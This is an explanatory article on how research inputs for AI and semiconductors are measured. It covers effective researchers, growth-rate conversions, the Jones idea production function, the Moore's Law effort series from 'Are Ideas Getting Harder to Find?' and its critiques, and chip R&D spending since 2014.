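# Measuring the growth of AI research inputs: investment, researchers and semiconductor research

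## Research inputs, effective researchers and rates of growth

Research inputs are the resources a field uses to do research, including scientists' and engineers' time, equipment, materials and, in artificial intelligence (AI), a great deal of computing. Research outputs are the results, such as denser computer chips, higher crop yields, or an AI model that reaches the same standard with less computing. Economists began measuring the two together to explain why economies grow, and people who study AI have adopted their methods. The spending, staff and chips behind AI have all grown fast in recent years, and forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how fast this growth is and how long it can continue.

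### Why anyone counts inputs

A record of progress cannot by itself show whether research is getting easier or harder. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for decades. The same thousand engineers might have produced every doubling, or each doubling might have needed far more engineers than the one before, and the graph of transistor counts would look the same either way. To tell the cases apart, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into a product:

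growth rate = research productivity × number of effective researchers

Research productivity here is defined as the growth rate divided by research effort, so the hard part is measuring the effort. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort in the US economy as a whole rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Growth in total factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) fell by a bit less than half over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

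If research keeps getting harder, a field must increase its research effort every year to keep its growth rate steady, and growth slows when the effort stops increasing. Bloom and colleagues call this the "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

Shortages of power or capital could slow the growth of computing for AI, while AI systems could themselves add to research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the second possibility. Their test for whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any outside growth in inputs has three terms. One is the return to research, and estimating it from past data requires knowing how fast research effort has grown.

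"AI investment" can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse. A research budget is a flow, measured in dollars per year, that covers salaries, electricity and rented computing. A data centre is part of a stock. The company pays for it once, as capital expenditure, and uses it for years, whether for research or serving customers. The computing that research uses in a given year is the number of chip-hours that go to experiments, which construction costs don't measure. Headcount is also a stock. A laboratory that grows steadily from 100 researchers in January to 300 in December has used about 200 researcher-years of labour.

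Investment in companies is further removed from research. When one firm buys another, the money goes to the acquired firm's shareholders, and research effort may not change. A funding round gives a company cash, but the company may spend it over three years and use some of it for advertising.

### Effective researchers

The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Suppose a field's spending rises from 100 to 200 while skilled wages rise from 1 to 1.25. The number of effective researchers then rises by 60 per cent, from 100/1 = 100 to 200/1.25 = 160. It grows more slowly than spending because part of the extra spending went to higher wages. A wage or price index used to convert spending into quantities in this way is called a deflator.

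The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's salary, so it can differ from the number of scientists employed. Clancy illustrates this in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay in an OECD volume on AI in science. In the example, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000 (both adjusted for inflation). That makes 1,000 effective researchers in each year. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years. The other half buys $10 million of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million in 2000. The scientists of 2000 therefore have four times as much equipment and materials, but the number of effective researchers is the same.

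Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages to measure research input in units of people. In the growth models they test, a constant population can produce constant exponential growth, and spending per scientist rises as the economy gets richer. Dividing the growth rate by research spending without adjusting for wages would therefore show research productivity falling even if ideas were just as easy to find as before.

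Bloom and colleagues deflated research spending by the mean personal income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. An advantage of measuring spending instead of headcount is that less talented recruits earn less and so add less to the total. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that wider college attendance is a problem for this measure. If the average graduate is now less able than in 1970, the average graduate wage understates how much the wage of a researcher of fixed ability has risen, and the estimated growth in effective researchers is too high. They got similar results when they used GDP per person as the deflator.

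In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) are less sure that dividing spending by wages accounts for differences in researchers' talent. They cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one even after this adjustment. A related problem arises in AI if pay for specialists rises faster than pay for graduates in general, because dividing by the general wage then makes higher pay look like more research.

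Computing is the hardest input to adjust for price changes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made deflator fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not. Suppose research spending doubles again, but all of it goes on chips and the price of a given amount of computing falls by a fifth. The money buys 2/0.8 = 2.5 times as much computing, whereas the wage deflator in the earlier example gave 1.6 times as much effort. Both figures are legitimate. Cheaper chips count as higher research productivity under the wage deflator and as more input under the chip-price deflator, so combining the input series from one method with the productivity estimate from the other produces errors. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to track each input separately and weight its growth by its share of research spending.

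### Converting between growth rates

Writers on this subject state growth in at least four ways. The yearly multiple, *m*, is the factor by which something grows in a year. The percentage growth is 100 × (*m* − 1). The logarithmic rate is the natural logarithm, ln *m*, and the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln *m*, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Yearly multiple | Percentage growth | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time |
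|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 0.049 | 14.2 years |
| 1.41 | 41% | 0.347 | 2 years |
| 1.6 | 60% | 0.470 | about 18 months |
| 2 | 100% | 0.693 | 1 year |
| 3 | 200% | 1.099 | about 7.6 months |

When growth is slow, the annual percentage increase and the logarithmic growth rate are nearly equal, so economists often don't specify which they mean. The gap widens as growth gets faster. Bloom and colleagues describe a doubling every two years as growth of 35 per cent a year, which is a logarithmic rate; the annual increase is 41 per cent. For a tripling every year, the logarithmic rate is 110 per cent and the annual increase is 200 per cent.

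The average yearly growth rate is the natural logarithm of the total growth factor divided by the number of years. American research effort rose 23-fold over about 72 years, so it grew by ln 23 / 72, or about 4.3 per cent a year.

Logarithmic rates are the right ones for this work because they give correct results when subtracted or divided. In the example above, spending growth of 0.693 minus wage growth of 0.223 leaves 0.470, the logarithm of 1.6, which is growth of 60 per cent. Subtracting the percentages (100 minus 25) would wrongly give 75 per cent. If a technology improves threefold a year while research effort doubles each year, the ratio of their growth rates is 1.099/0.693, about 1.6, whereas dividing the percentages (200 by 100) gives 2.

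### The Jones law of motion

An idea production function is an equation linking the rate of technical progress to research input and to the level of technology already reached. Most work on AI uses a version that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models implied that a bigger research effort would produce permanently faster growth, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. Erdil and colleagues write the law of motion as

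$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, the level of the technology (for example, transistors per chip or the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given score). *I* is research input per year. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall scale, and its value depends on the units.

The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder research gets as the technology advances. If β = 0.5, a fourfold improvement in *A* halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. If β = 0, research gets no harder, and if λ = 1 as well, the equation reduces to the kind of model Jones rejected.

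The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much growth increases with research effort at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. Below 1, growth less than doubles, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main results, reasoning that their spending measure already gives less weight to weaker recruits and that there is no consensus in the literature on another value. They also checked λ = 3/4, and noted that a different λ changes the size of the decline in research productivity but not its direction.

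If a technology is improving at a logarithmic rate of 30 per cent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and research effort is then held constant, the equation implies that the technology keeps improving but at a falling rate, which reaches 12 per cent after ten years. By then the technology is about six times better than at the start, whereas steady growth would have made it twenty times better.

The case β = 1 is central to a long-running argument about whether ideas are getting harder to find. With β = 1, constant effort produces constant absolute gains, so percentage growth falls each year. Clancy describes roughly this pattern for American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed about level and yields rose by some 1.5 bushels per acre each year, so annual growth fell from 1.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find,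 while some of their critics would not, since the yearly gain never shrank. Both sides could use the same equation, but they disagree about what the phrase should mean.

The ratio of the two exponents, *r* = λ/β, is the returns to research. Solving the equation shows where it comes from:

$$A_T^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \beta\theta\int_0^T I_t^{\lambda}\,dt$$

This gives the level of the technology after *T* years from its starting level, and the integral adds up all the effort in between. If effort were one per cent higher in every year, *A* would end up about λ/β per cent higher, once the starting level has become small by comparison. If *A* grows at a steady rate, the right side of the law of motion must be constant, so λ times the growth rate of *I* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. The returns to research, *r* = λ/β, then equal output growth divided by input growth. Erdil and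 colleagues apply this to American data for 1948 to 2014, when total factor productivity grew 1.41 per cent a year and research input grew 5.15 per cent, and get an *r* of about 0.27. A full statistical fit gave nearly the same answer in that case, 0.245.

The shortcut of dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input can also give badly wrong estimates of the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using the number of tests its developers ran as the input. Software efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and testing 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives 2.4. Fitting the law of motion to the whole series gave 0.825, about a third as much. The shortcut assumes that both input and efficiency grow steadily, which is often untrue in a field with a short history. For example, if a laboratory has spent the same amount every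 year since it opened, its yearly effort has not grown, but its cumulative effort doubles between year five and year ten. Dividing by the growth of yearly effort would then make the returns look infinite. Much of AI research is young enough that a milder form of this error is a real risk.

### Narrow and broad measures

All of this assumes we know what to count as *I*. A narrow measure includes only the people or money devoted directly to the technology, while a broad measure includes the wider field. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could count only those who build the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The choice matters most when a field is new, because the narrow count starts near zero.

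In a hypothetical example, a new branch of software research has 10 specialists within a wider field of 1,000 people. A decade later, the branch has 500 and the wider field 2,000, so the narrow count has grown 50-fold while the broad one has doubled. If the technology improved tenfold in that time, the shortcut puts the returns to research at ln 10/ln 50, or 0.59, on the narrow count, and at ln 10/ln 2, or 3.3, on the broad one. Narrow counts miss ideas from neighbouring work, and broad ones include many people who contributed nothing, so the true value probably lies somewhere in this wide range.

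Erdil and colleagues found that testing which input series best predicts progress is seldom a workable way to choose between them. In the American productivity data, research input and productivity rise together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 yearly observations provide about as much information for separating λ from β as 3 independent ones would. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that the measured input has no effect on progress (p = 0.13). They could reject it for the chess data (p = 0.004). They conclude that anyone who believes that more researchers produced America's productivity growth must believe it on other grounds.

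Sometimes it is not possible to build a defensible series for research inputs. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes all contributed, and they could not assemble the research behind every one. Semiconductors were easier to measure, but the estimates of growth in research effort since 1971 still ranged from eightfold on a narrow count to 26-fold on a broad one, with a baseline of 18-fold.

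## The research effort behind Moore's Law, 1971 to 2014

The eightfold, 18-fold and 26-fold estimates all use the same company accounts. They differ in how much of each company's research spending Bloom and colleagues counted toward Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer processor doubles about every two years.

### Whose research counts

The measure of research effort starts with the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide, taken from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. The list includes Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, and once-prominent firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. A series built only from recent leaders would start close to zero and then appear to grow enormously, because Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's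 research spending in 1971.

Many of these companies also did research on other things, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research spending went into chips. They took the company's American patents from PATSTAT, a worldwide patent database, and calculated the share in class H01L, the international category for semiconductor devices. A company that spent $100 million on research and had 30 per cent of its patents in that class would count as spending $30 million on chips. They used a moving average of the share to limit the effect of any one unusual year.

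The narrow count applies this patent share to every firm, including the chip specialists. Semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8 per cent in 2010, so the narrow count includes most of Intel's early research but very little of its recent research. The broad count includes all research at specialists such as Intel and National Semiconductor, and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM, RCA and Samsung.

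In some versions the economists also halved the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix, which focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars. Even these firms' semiconductor patents may have little to do with Moore's Law. The baseline appears to be the broad count without the halving, since the published variants cover the other three combinations of count and weighting.

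Patent shares are a rough guide to spending because a dollar of research may yield more patents in one field than in another. If a company patents its circuit designs and keeps its manufacturing methods secret, the narrow count will understate its chip research.

The last step is to divide research spending by American graduate income. In the study's data files, which the blog Nintil reworked, that income rises from $48,450 in 1995 to $92,898 in 2015. A company that doubled its research budget over those twenty years therefore shows only about 4 per cent growth in research effort.

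The method uses the American wage for every firm on the list, including those in Taiwan and Europe, and Nintil questions whether this is valid. The series understates the growth in effort if research moved towards countries with lower salaries, because each dollar then hired more people than the method assumes. It overstates the growth at firms in those countries if salaries there rose faster than American ones.

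### Why output is a constant 35 per cent

The output measure is the number of transistors on a computer's central processor chip. The counts from 1971 onward lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Bloom and colleagues used a single logarithmic growth rate of 35 per cent a year for the whole period instead of measuring growth decade by decade. They describe this as growth in chip density, although a chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger.

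The choice also follows from how they define an idea. They use a convention from growth theory that counts each improvement of a fixed percentage in the technology as one idea, because ideas have no natural unit. Steady exponential growth then means a steady flow of ideas.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures Moore's Law by transistor counts, the original and most famous form of the law, though it could have used computing performance per watt or the cost of information technology. According to the paper, any recent slowdown in Moore's Law would strengthen its finding that research productivity has fallen. According to Nintil, transistor counts have kept up their pace better than single-thread performance or computations per dollar, so either of those measures would show a larger fall.

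Research effort rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014 while output growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The study reports this fall as 6.8 per cent a year, which is a logarithmic rate. Dividing the natural logarithm of 18 (2.89) by 43 years gives 6.7 per cent. The difference is due to rounding, as a factor of 18.6 would give 6.8. In ordinary annual percentages, effort rose about 7 per cent a year, doubling roughly every ten years, and research productivity fell about 6.5 per cent a year.

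When output growth is constant, research productivity is inversely proportional to research effort. The 6.8 per cent annual fall in productivity therefore follows from the effort series and the judgement that Moore's Law held steady, and is not a separate finding.

### The alternative series

The working paper adds up the spending in five other ways. The last column below is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by 35 per cent. When λ is 1, this equals β, the exponent for how quickly research gets harder.

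| Series | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Research productivity, yearly change | Years for productivity to halve | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10.3 | 0.19 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | −4.8% | 14.5 | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | −5.6% | 12.3 | 0.16 |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | −7.6% | 9.1 | 0.22 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 | 0.39 |
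| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 | 0.39 |

Halving the weight of the conglomerates makes research effort grow faster, since it removes proportionally more spending from the 1971 total than from the 2014 total. This is probably because conglomerates such as IBM and RCA did a larger share of the world's chip research in the early years.

The two bottom rows measure the growth of two companies that were tiny in 1971, so they are a poor guide to the field. Among the series that cover the whole industry, the total rise ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold. The yearly growth rate varies much less, from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent, because small differences in the yearly rate compound over 43 years. These series are therefore more reliable for the growth rate of research effort than for how many times harder chip research has become.

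All the whole-industry series give a low β. The working paper compares semiconductors with the American economy, four crops and a sample of listed companies. In the crop rows, the first figure covers only seed research, and the second also includes research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

| Case | Period | Research productivity, yearly change | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
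| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity has fallen faster in semiconductors than in the economy as a whole, even though the β for semiconductors is only about a seventeenth as large. Bloom and colleagues attribute the faster fall to growth in research effort. Each percentage gain in transistor counts makes the next only slightly harder to get, but the industry made an enormous number of these gains because it kept adding researchers. They suggest that the extra spending was worthwhile because chips are useful almost everywhere, so demand for better ones grew very fast.

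The returns to research equal 1/β when λ is 1. By this measure, a one per cent increase in cumulative research effort raised the number of transistors per chip by about 5 per cent. Across the whole economy, the same increase raised productivity by about 0.3 per cent, close to the 0.27 per cent that Erdil and colleagues estimated for a somewhat different period.

Even with β at 0.2, growth in research effort matters a great deal. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the law of motion implies that transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with about three-million-fold under unbroken doubling every two years. Their growth would have slowed from 35 per cent a year to about 9 per cent.

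β also depends on the choice of output measure. With the same effort series, a measure that grew half as fast as transistor counts would double β. The figure of 0.2 is for transistor counts and may not hold for the speed or price of computing.

### Firms that do not belong, and firms that are missing

Some objections to the study concern the count of researchers. If they are right, the effort series is wrong, and so is every estimate that uses it. Objections about what the 35 per cent means or why productivity fell do not affect the series.

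The longest critique is a 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. One complaint is that the count includes companies with no obvious part in Moore's Law. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but pay other companies to manufacture them, together contribute about 102,000 effective researchers to the 2014 total in one of the study's broad counts. According to a letter in the essay from someone who worked for two of the firms in the data, most development work at such companies goes into products like sensors, amplifiers, power supplies and radio chips, which are often made with low-density processes.

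The criticism is reasonable, but it applies less to some firms than to others. The study measures transistors on finished processors, which have to be designed, so there is a better case for counting a designer of large processors than a maker of radio chips. The narrow count also excludes some irrelevant research, because it includes only the share of a firm's spending that matches its semiconductor patents. It can't exclude all of it, because a patent on a solar cell or an image sensor may fall into the same class as a patent on a smaller transistor, and these other uses of semiconductors have multiplied since the 1970s.

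Nintil tried a stricter list that left out every company that designs chips and kept only the equipment makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Their research spending rose about 15-fold in dollars between 1995 and 2015, and about 8.1-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil took the 8.1-fold rise as support for the study, since it matches the eightfold rise in the narrow series.

Both series rose eightfold, but this is a coincidence. The narrow series took 43 years, growing about 4.8 per cent a year, while the stricter list took only 20, growing about 10.5 per cent a year. Removing the chip designers therefore did not lower the growth rate, at least for those two decades. Part of the faster growth may come from following one young company as it became a giant, which is also a problem with the Intel-only series.

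Nintil also reports that deflating by consumer prices instead of wages gives nearly the same rise, 8.3-fold. That figure is miscalculated, because the post puts inflation over the period at 55.5 per cent but divides by 1.8. Dividing by 1.555 gives a rise of nearly tenfold. The conclusion still holds, but the choice of deflator matters more than the post suggests.

The count also leaves out research in universities, government laboratories and privately held firms, because Compustat covers only listed companies. This does not distort the growth rate if the missing share stays the same over time. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their result would be misleading if they had understated research more in the early years than in later ones.

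The 1971 figure could easily have missed half of the relevant research. If it did, and the 2014 figure missed none, the true rise would be ninefold. To eliminate the rise, the 1971 count would have to have missed 17 of every 18 researchers, which is hard to believe.

### Whether the added researchers were as good

Spending might also overstate effort if salaries do not fully correct for less able recruits, the possibility that the economists Ekerdt and Wu raise.

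A field might employ 100 researchers at a salary of 1 each, then hire 100 more who are half as productive. If the newcomers earn half as much, spending rises from 100 to 150, matching the growth in useful effort. If everyone earns the same, spending doubles to 200, although useful effort has still grown only to 150. Spending therefore measures useful effort accurately only if pay falls in proportion to research ability.

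Guzey and colleagues offer some evidence that differences in pay do not fully reflect differences in talent. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 22 per cent more than the average male graduate. William Shockley, co-inventor of the transistor, had the highest salary at the company he founded in 1956, but it was only five times the lowest. The most gifted people were surely worth far more to the industry than these pay gaps suggest.

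Such cases show that pay doesn't always reflect talent. They don't show that the average talent in chip research fell between 1971 and 2014, which would distort the trend, and the essay acknowledges that it has no solid data on this. As indirect evidence, it notes that Google paid new software engineers a starting salary of about $187,000 while Intel paid $102,000, and infers that Intel was no longer competing for the same people. But the wage correction accounts for this gap, because if Intel hires less sought-after engineers and pays them less, its research spending is also lower. The correction fails only to the extent that the gap in ability is wider than the gap in pay.

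If the average wage-adjusted dollar bought half as much research ability in 2014 as in 1971, research effort would have risen ninefold, or 5.1 per cent a year, instead of the baseline 18-fold. The rise would disappear only if each dollar bought an eighteenth as much ability in 2014 as in 1971, or an eighth as much on the narrow count.

Guzey and colleagues combine several objections to show that this might be possible:

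1. They start from the narrow count, which reduces the rise from 18-fold to eightfold.
2. They suppose that half of the remaining semiconductor research had nothing to do with density, which leaves fourfold.
3. They suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, and that this cut the ideas per person by a factor of four. No rise is left.
4. They suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies made research twice as hard to do, which would mean that ideas had become twice as easy to find.

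Only the first step uses a measured figure for the semiconductor industry. The factor of four in the third step comes from studies of how often mathematically gifted young people in different ability groups later earn patents or doctorates, and the essay applies it to the whole chip industry. Even if large companies waste their researchers' time, the industry still employs and pays those researchers, so the fourth step doesn't correct the count.

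The essay describes the exercise as hypothetical and says it is implausible that the number of researchers needed to double transistor counts stayed constant. In a reply dated September 2021, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb made the same point by asking whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's Law in 2005 as in 1975.

The objections make the lower end of the range more credible, though no one in this exchange argues that research effort stayed flat. The true rise could be less than eightfold if researchers' talent fell a good deal. A smaller rise would lower the estimated β for semiconductors and raise the estimated returns to research.

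### What it means for ideas to get harder to find

The first dispute over the conclusion is about how to define an idea. Guzey and colleagues point out that the number of transistors added to a chip each year was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, an 18-fold rise in researchers produced 1.16 million times as many ideas a year, so research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. If an idea adds a fixed percentage, productivity fell 18-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, also questions why the percentage version should be the benchmark.

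Bloom and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper. They call their definition convenient and say a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Guzey and colleagues reply that Bloom's team doesn't apply the definition consistently. In the medical cases, Bloom's team counts years of life saved because, they say, life expectancy rises in a straight line. But they use percentage growth for crop yields, which also rose in roughly a straight line.

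The economists replied to the essay that linear growth only strengthens their case, because if the same absolute gain each year already takes ever more researchers, steady percentage growth would take even more. This is a good answer to the question about exponential growth. It doesn't justify the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", because someone who asks that probably isn't asking about growth at a fixed percentage.

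The definition of an "idea" matters little for measuring research inputs. Under either definition, research effort grew about 7 per cent a year while transistor counts grew 35 per cent. A forecast that assumes this relationship will continue therefore gives the same result under both.

A second dispute is about how far findings from one technology apply to research in general. An economist studying computing a century ago would have counted research on gears or electrical relays and missed the transistor. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Nicholas Bloom himself said that progress in individual areas obviously slows down, and that the question is whether enough new fields arise to offset this.

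The original study used the semiconductor case for a narrower purpose, to test a defense of the older growth models. In the late 1990s several economists had argued that the number of products grows with the economy. Total research could then rise while research on each product stayed flat, and that constant research would still produce constant growth within each product. Moore's Law describes progress in something close to a single product, and the research behind it did not stay flat. Even the eightfold estimate of the increase in research is hard to reconcile with those models.

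For the wider question, Bloom and colleagues rely on total factor productivity, which is a poor measure of invention. Guzey and colleagues note that American productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the transistor count of Intel's processors rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Applied to those years, the formula gives negative research productivity, as if technology had gone backwards. Oil shocks and recessions explain the fall much better. Averaging over eight decades smooths out such episodes, but it can't remove a lasting gap between what researchers invent and what the productivity statistics record.

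### Evidence from companies in the United States, Germany and China

Bloom and colleagues also tested whether their case studies were typical by looking at American listed companies that reported research spending from 1980 onwards. They measured output as a company's growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or revenue per worker, averaged over each decade, and input again as the number of effective researchers. Research productivity fell by about 9 per cent a year on average across these samples. Fewer than 5 per cent of the companies had roughly constant research productivity, changing by less than 1 per cent a year in either direction.

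The sample is biased towards finding a decline in some ways and against it in others. The economists dropped any decade in which a company's output shrank, reasoning that innovation doesn't cause sales to fall. A company that did well in its first decade and merely survived in its second therefore stays in the sample and shows a large decline, while one that collapsed is excluded. When they kept the failing companies and set their growth to 1 per cent, the yearly fall over three decades was 10.3 per cent, compared with 11.1 in the main version, so excluding them made little difference.

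Böing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to panels of firms in Germany and China, and Nintil reports that they found the same decline in both countries. This makes it harder to attribute the decline to something peculiar to American companies or research policy. The two countries differ greatly, since Chinese firms spent much of this period catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

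However, the replication has the same weakness as the original. It measures ideas by the growth of companies, which can slow for reasons unrelated to their research. A firm's sales may stall because its market fills up or its competitors improve just as fast, even if its researchers are as inventive as ever.

### Whether markets have slowed instead of ideas

An essay in the magazine Asterisk bases a rival explanation on this weakness. It draws on *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who link census records of American firms to their patents and count the patents directly instead of inferring ideas from growth. The average firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by about 50 per cent since 1977. The ratio varies too much between firms for Fort and colleagues to be sure it has risen, but it has clearly not fallen as the growth-based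 method implies.

Because a rise in patents could reflect only more trivial ones, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, which they identify by text that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Firms now produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, but the average patent's stock market value has fallen.

Asterisk concludes that companies still invent as well as before but earn less from it. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average American firm's productivity has grown as fast as ever while less productive firms have gained market share. If better firms don't displace worse ones, good inventions spread slowly and national productivity grows slowly, even when laboratories are doing well.

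Patents also have problems as a measure of ideas. Companies can change how many patents they file for each invention for reasons that have little to do with research, such as defending themselves in lawsuits. A rise in patents per dollar may therefore reflect a change in legal strategy. The wording test helps, but a patent may resemble later ones because it belongs to a crowded field where everyone files similar claims. The patent evidence and the growth evidence both rest on doubtful measures of ideas, and neither refutes the other.

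The market explanation applies most directly to national productivity and company sales. It could also apply to crop yields, since yield figures come from real farms and farmers may be slow to buy better seed. It doesn't apply well to semiconductors, because a new processor counts towards Moore's Law as soon as it exists, whether or not its maker gains market share.

Weak competition could still have hurt chip research indirectly, by letting a dominant company become inefficient. Nintil suspects that this happened at Intel. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD's rose 2.4-fold. After 2016, single-thread performance improved about sixfold on AMD's processors and 1.5-fold on Intel's. But AMD had started from a much lower level, could learn from Intel's work, and had its chips made by TSMC, whose research does not appear in AMD's accounts. The comparison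 suggests that some of the industry's money was badly spent, but does not show how much.

Research in other industries could also have improved chips. A discovery in materials science, for example, might make transistors smaller without appearing in any chip company's budget. Bloom and colleagues argue that such outside help would make chip research look more productive, so it could explain a decline in research productivity only if it was greater in the 1970s than later. They know of no evidence that it was.

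Engineers now design chips with software that improves as chips do. Guzey and colleagues complain that the study left out gene sequencing because Moore's Law had contributed so much to it, yet kept Moore's Law, which benefits from its own progress in the same way. If anything, this feedback means that the underlying problems got harder faster than the effort series suggests, since chip research in 2014 required far more researchers even though they had much better tools.

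## Semiconductor research spending since 2014

Bloom and colleagues' series ends in 2014, before AI became a main source of demand for chips. Chip companies worldwide have nearly doubled their research spending since 2014. Growth was slow until about 2020 and much faster afterwards. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, accounts for about a quarter of the increase. In this section, growth rates over several years are logarithmic, and year-to-year changes are ordinary percentages.

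### Industry totals

The usual worldwide count comes from the McClean Report, a market review that the analysis firm TechInsights now publishes. IC Insights' *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015) put the research spending of all semiconductor companies at $56.0 billion in 2014. *Samsung's 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings*, a Particle.news summary of the TechInsights count for 2024, reports that the 20 largest firms spent $98.68 billion, roughly 96 per cent of the industry's total. The whole industry therefore spent about $103 billion, an increase of 6.1 per cent a year over the decade.

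Most of the growth came after 2020. Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* (2021) gives the IC Insights total for 2020 as $68.4 billion, which means growth of 3.3 per cent a year since 2014. That total may be too high. IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022) reports a 13 per cent rise to $71.4 billion in 2021, so IC Insights must by then have cut its 2020 figure to about $63 billion. Growth from 2020 to 2024 was 10 per cent a year from the higher figure and 12 per cent from the lower one. In 2021 IC Insights forecast spending of $89.3 billion for 2025, but the industry had passed that level by 2024.

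The yearly changes in this count are unreliable. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) reports that Intel's $16.0 billion was 16 per cent of the world total in 2023, which implies a total of about $100 billion. But the top 20 firms raised their spending by 17 per cent in 2024. If the total rose only from $100 billion to $103 billion, the smaller firms together must have cut their research spending by about three-quarters, which is not believable. TechInsights probably changed its list of firms or revised its figures. The ten-year growth rate is more reliable, because a 10 per cent error in either end point changes it by only about one percentage point.

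The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, compiles a separate series on research spending from the filings of US companies, including firms that design chips but don't manufacture them. Its *2019 SIA Factbook* gives $38.7 billion for 2018, and its *2025 SIA Factbook* gives $70.0 billion for 2024. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026), by the association's research director, LaRocca, reports a record $76.8 billion for 2025. Spending by US firms grew at a logarithmic rate of 9.8 per cent a year from 2018 to 2025. The association puts average annual growth since 2001 at 7.5 per cent, which implies a logarithmic rate of about 6.3 per cent before 2018.

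Chip sales are a poor substitute for data on research spending. US firms' sales rose by about a third in 2025, from $318 billion to $425 billion, while their research spending rose by 10 per cent to a record high. Research therefore fell from 22 to 18 per cent of sales.

### Spending by individual companies

Intel spent about $11.8 billion on semiconductor research in 2014, which was 21 per cent of the world total and twice as much as any competitor. Its spending reached $16.55 billion in 2024, up 3.1 per cent on the year before, according to TechSpot. Spending at other large firms grew much faster.

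| Companies | Earlier spending | Later spending | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firms worldwide | $56.0bn (2014) | about $103bn (2024) | 6.1% |
| US chip firms | $38.7bn (2018) | $76.8bn (2025) | 9.8% |
| Intel | about $11.8bn (2014) | $16.55bn (2024) | 3.4% |
| AMD | $1.06bn (2014) | $6.46bn (2024) | 18.1% |
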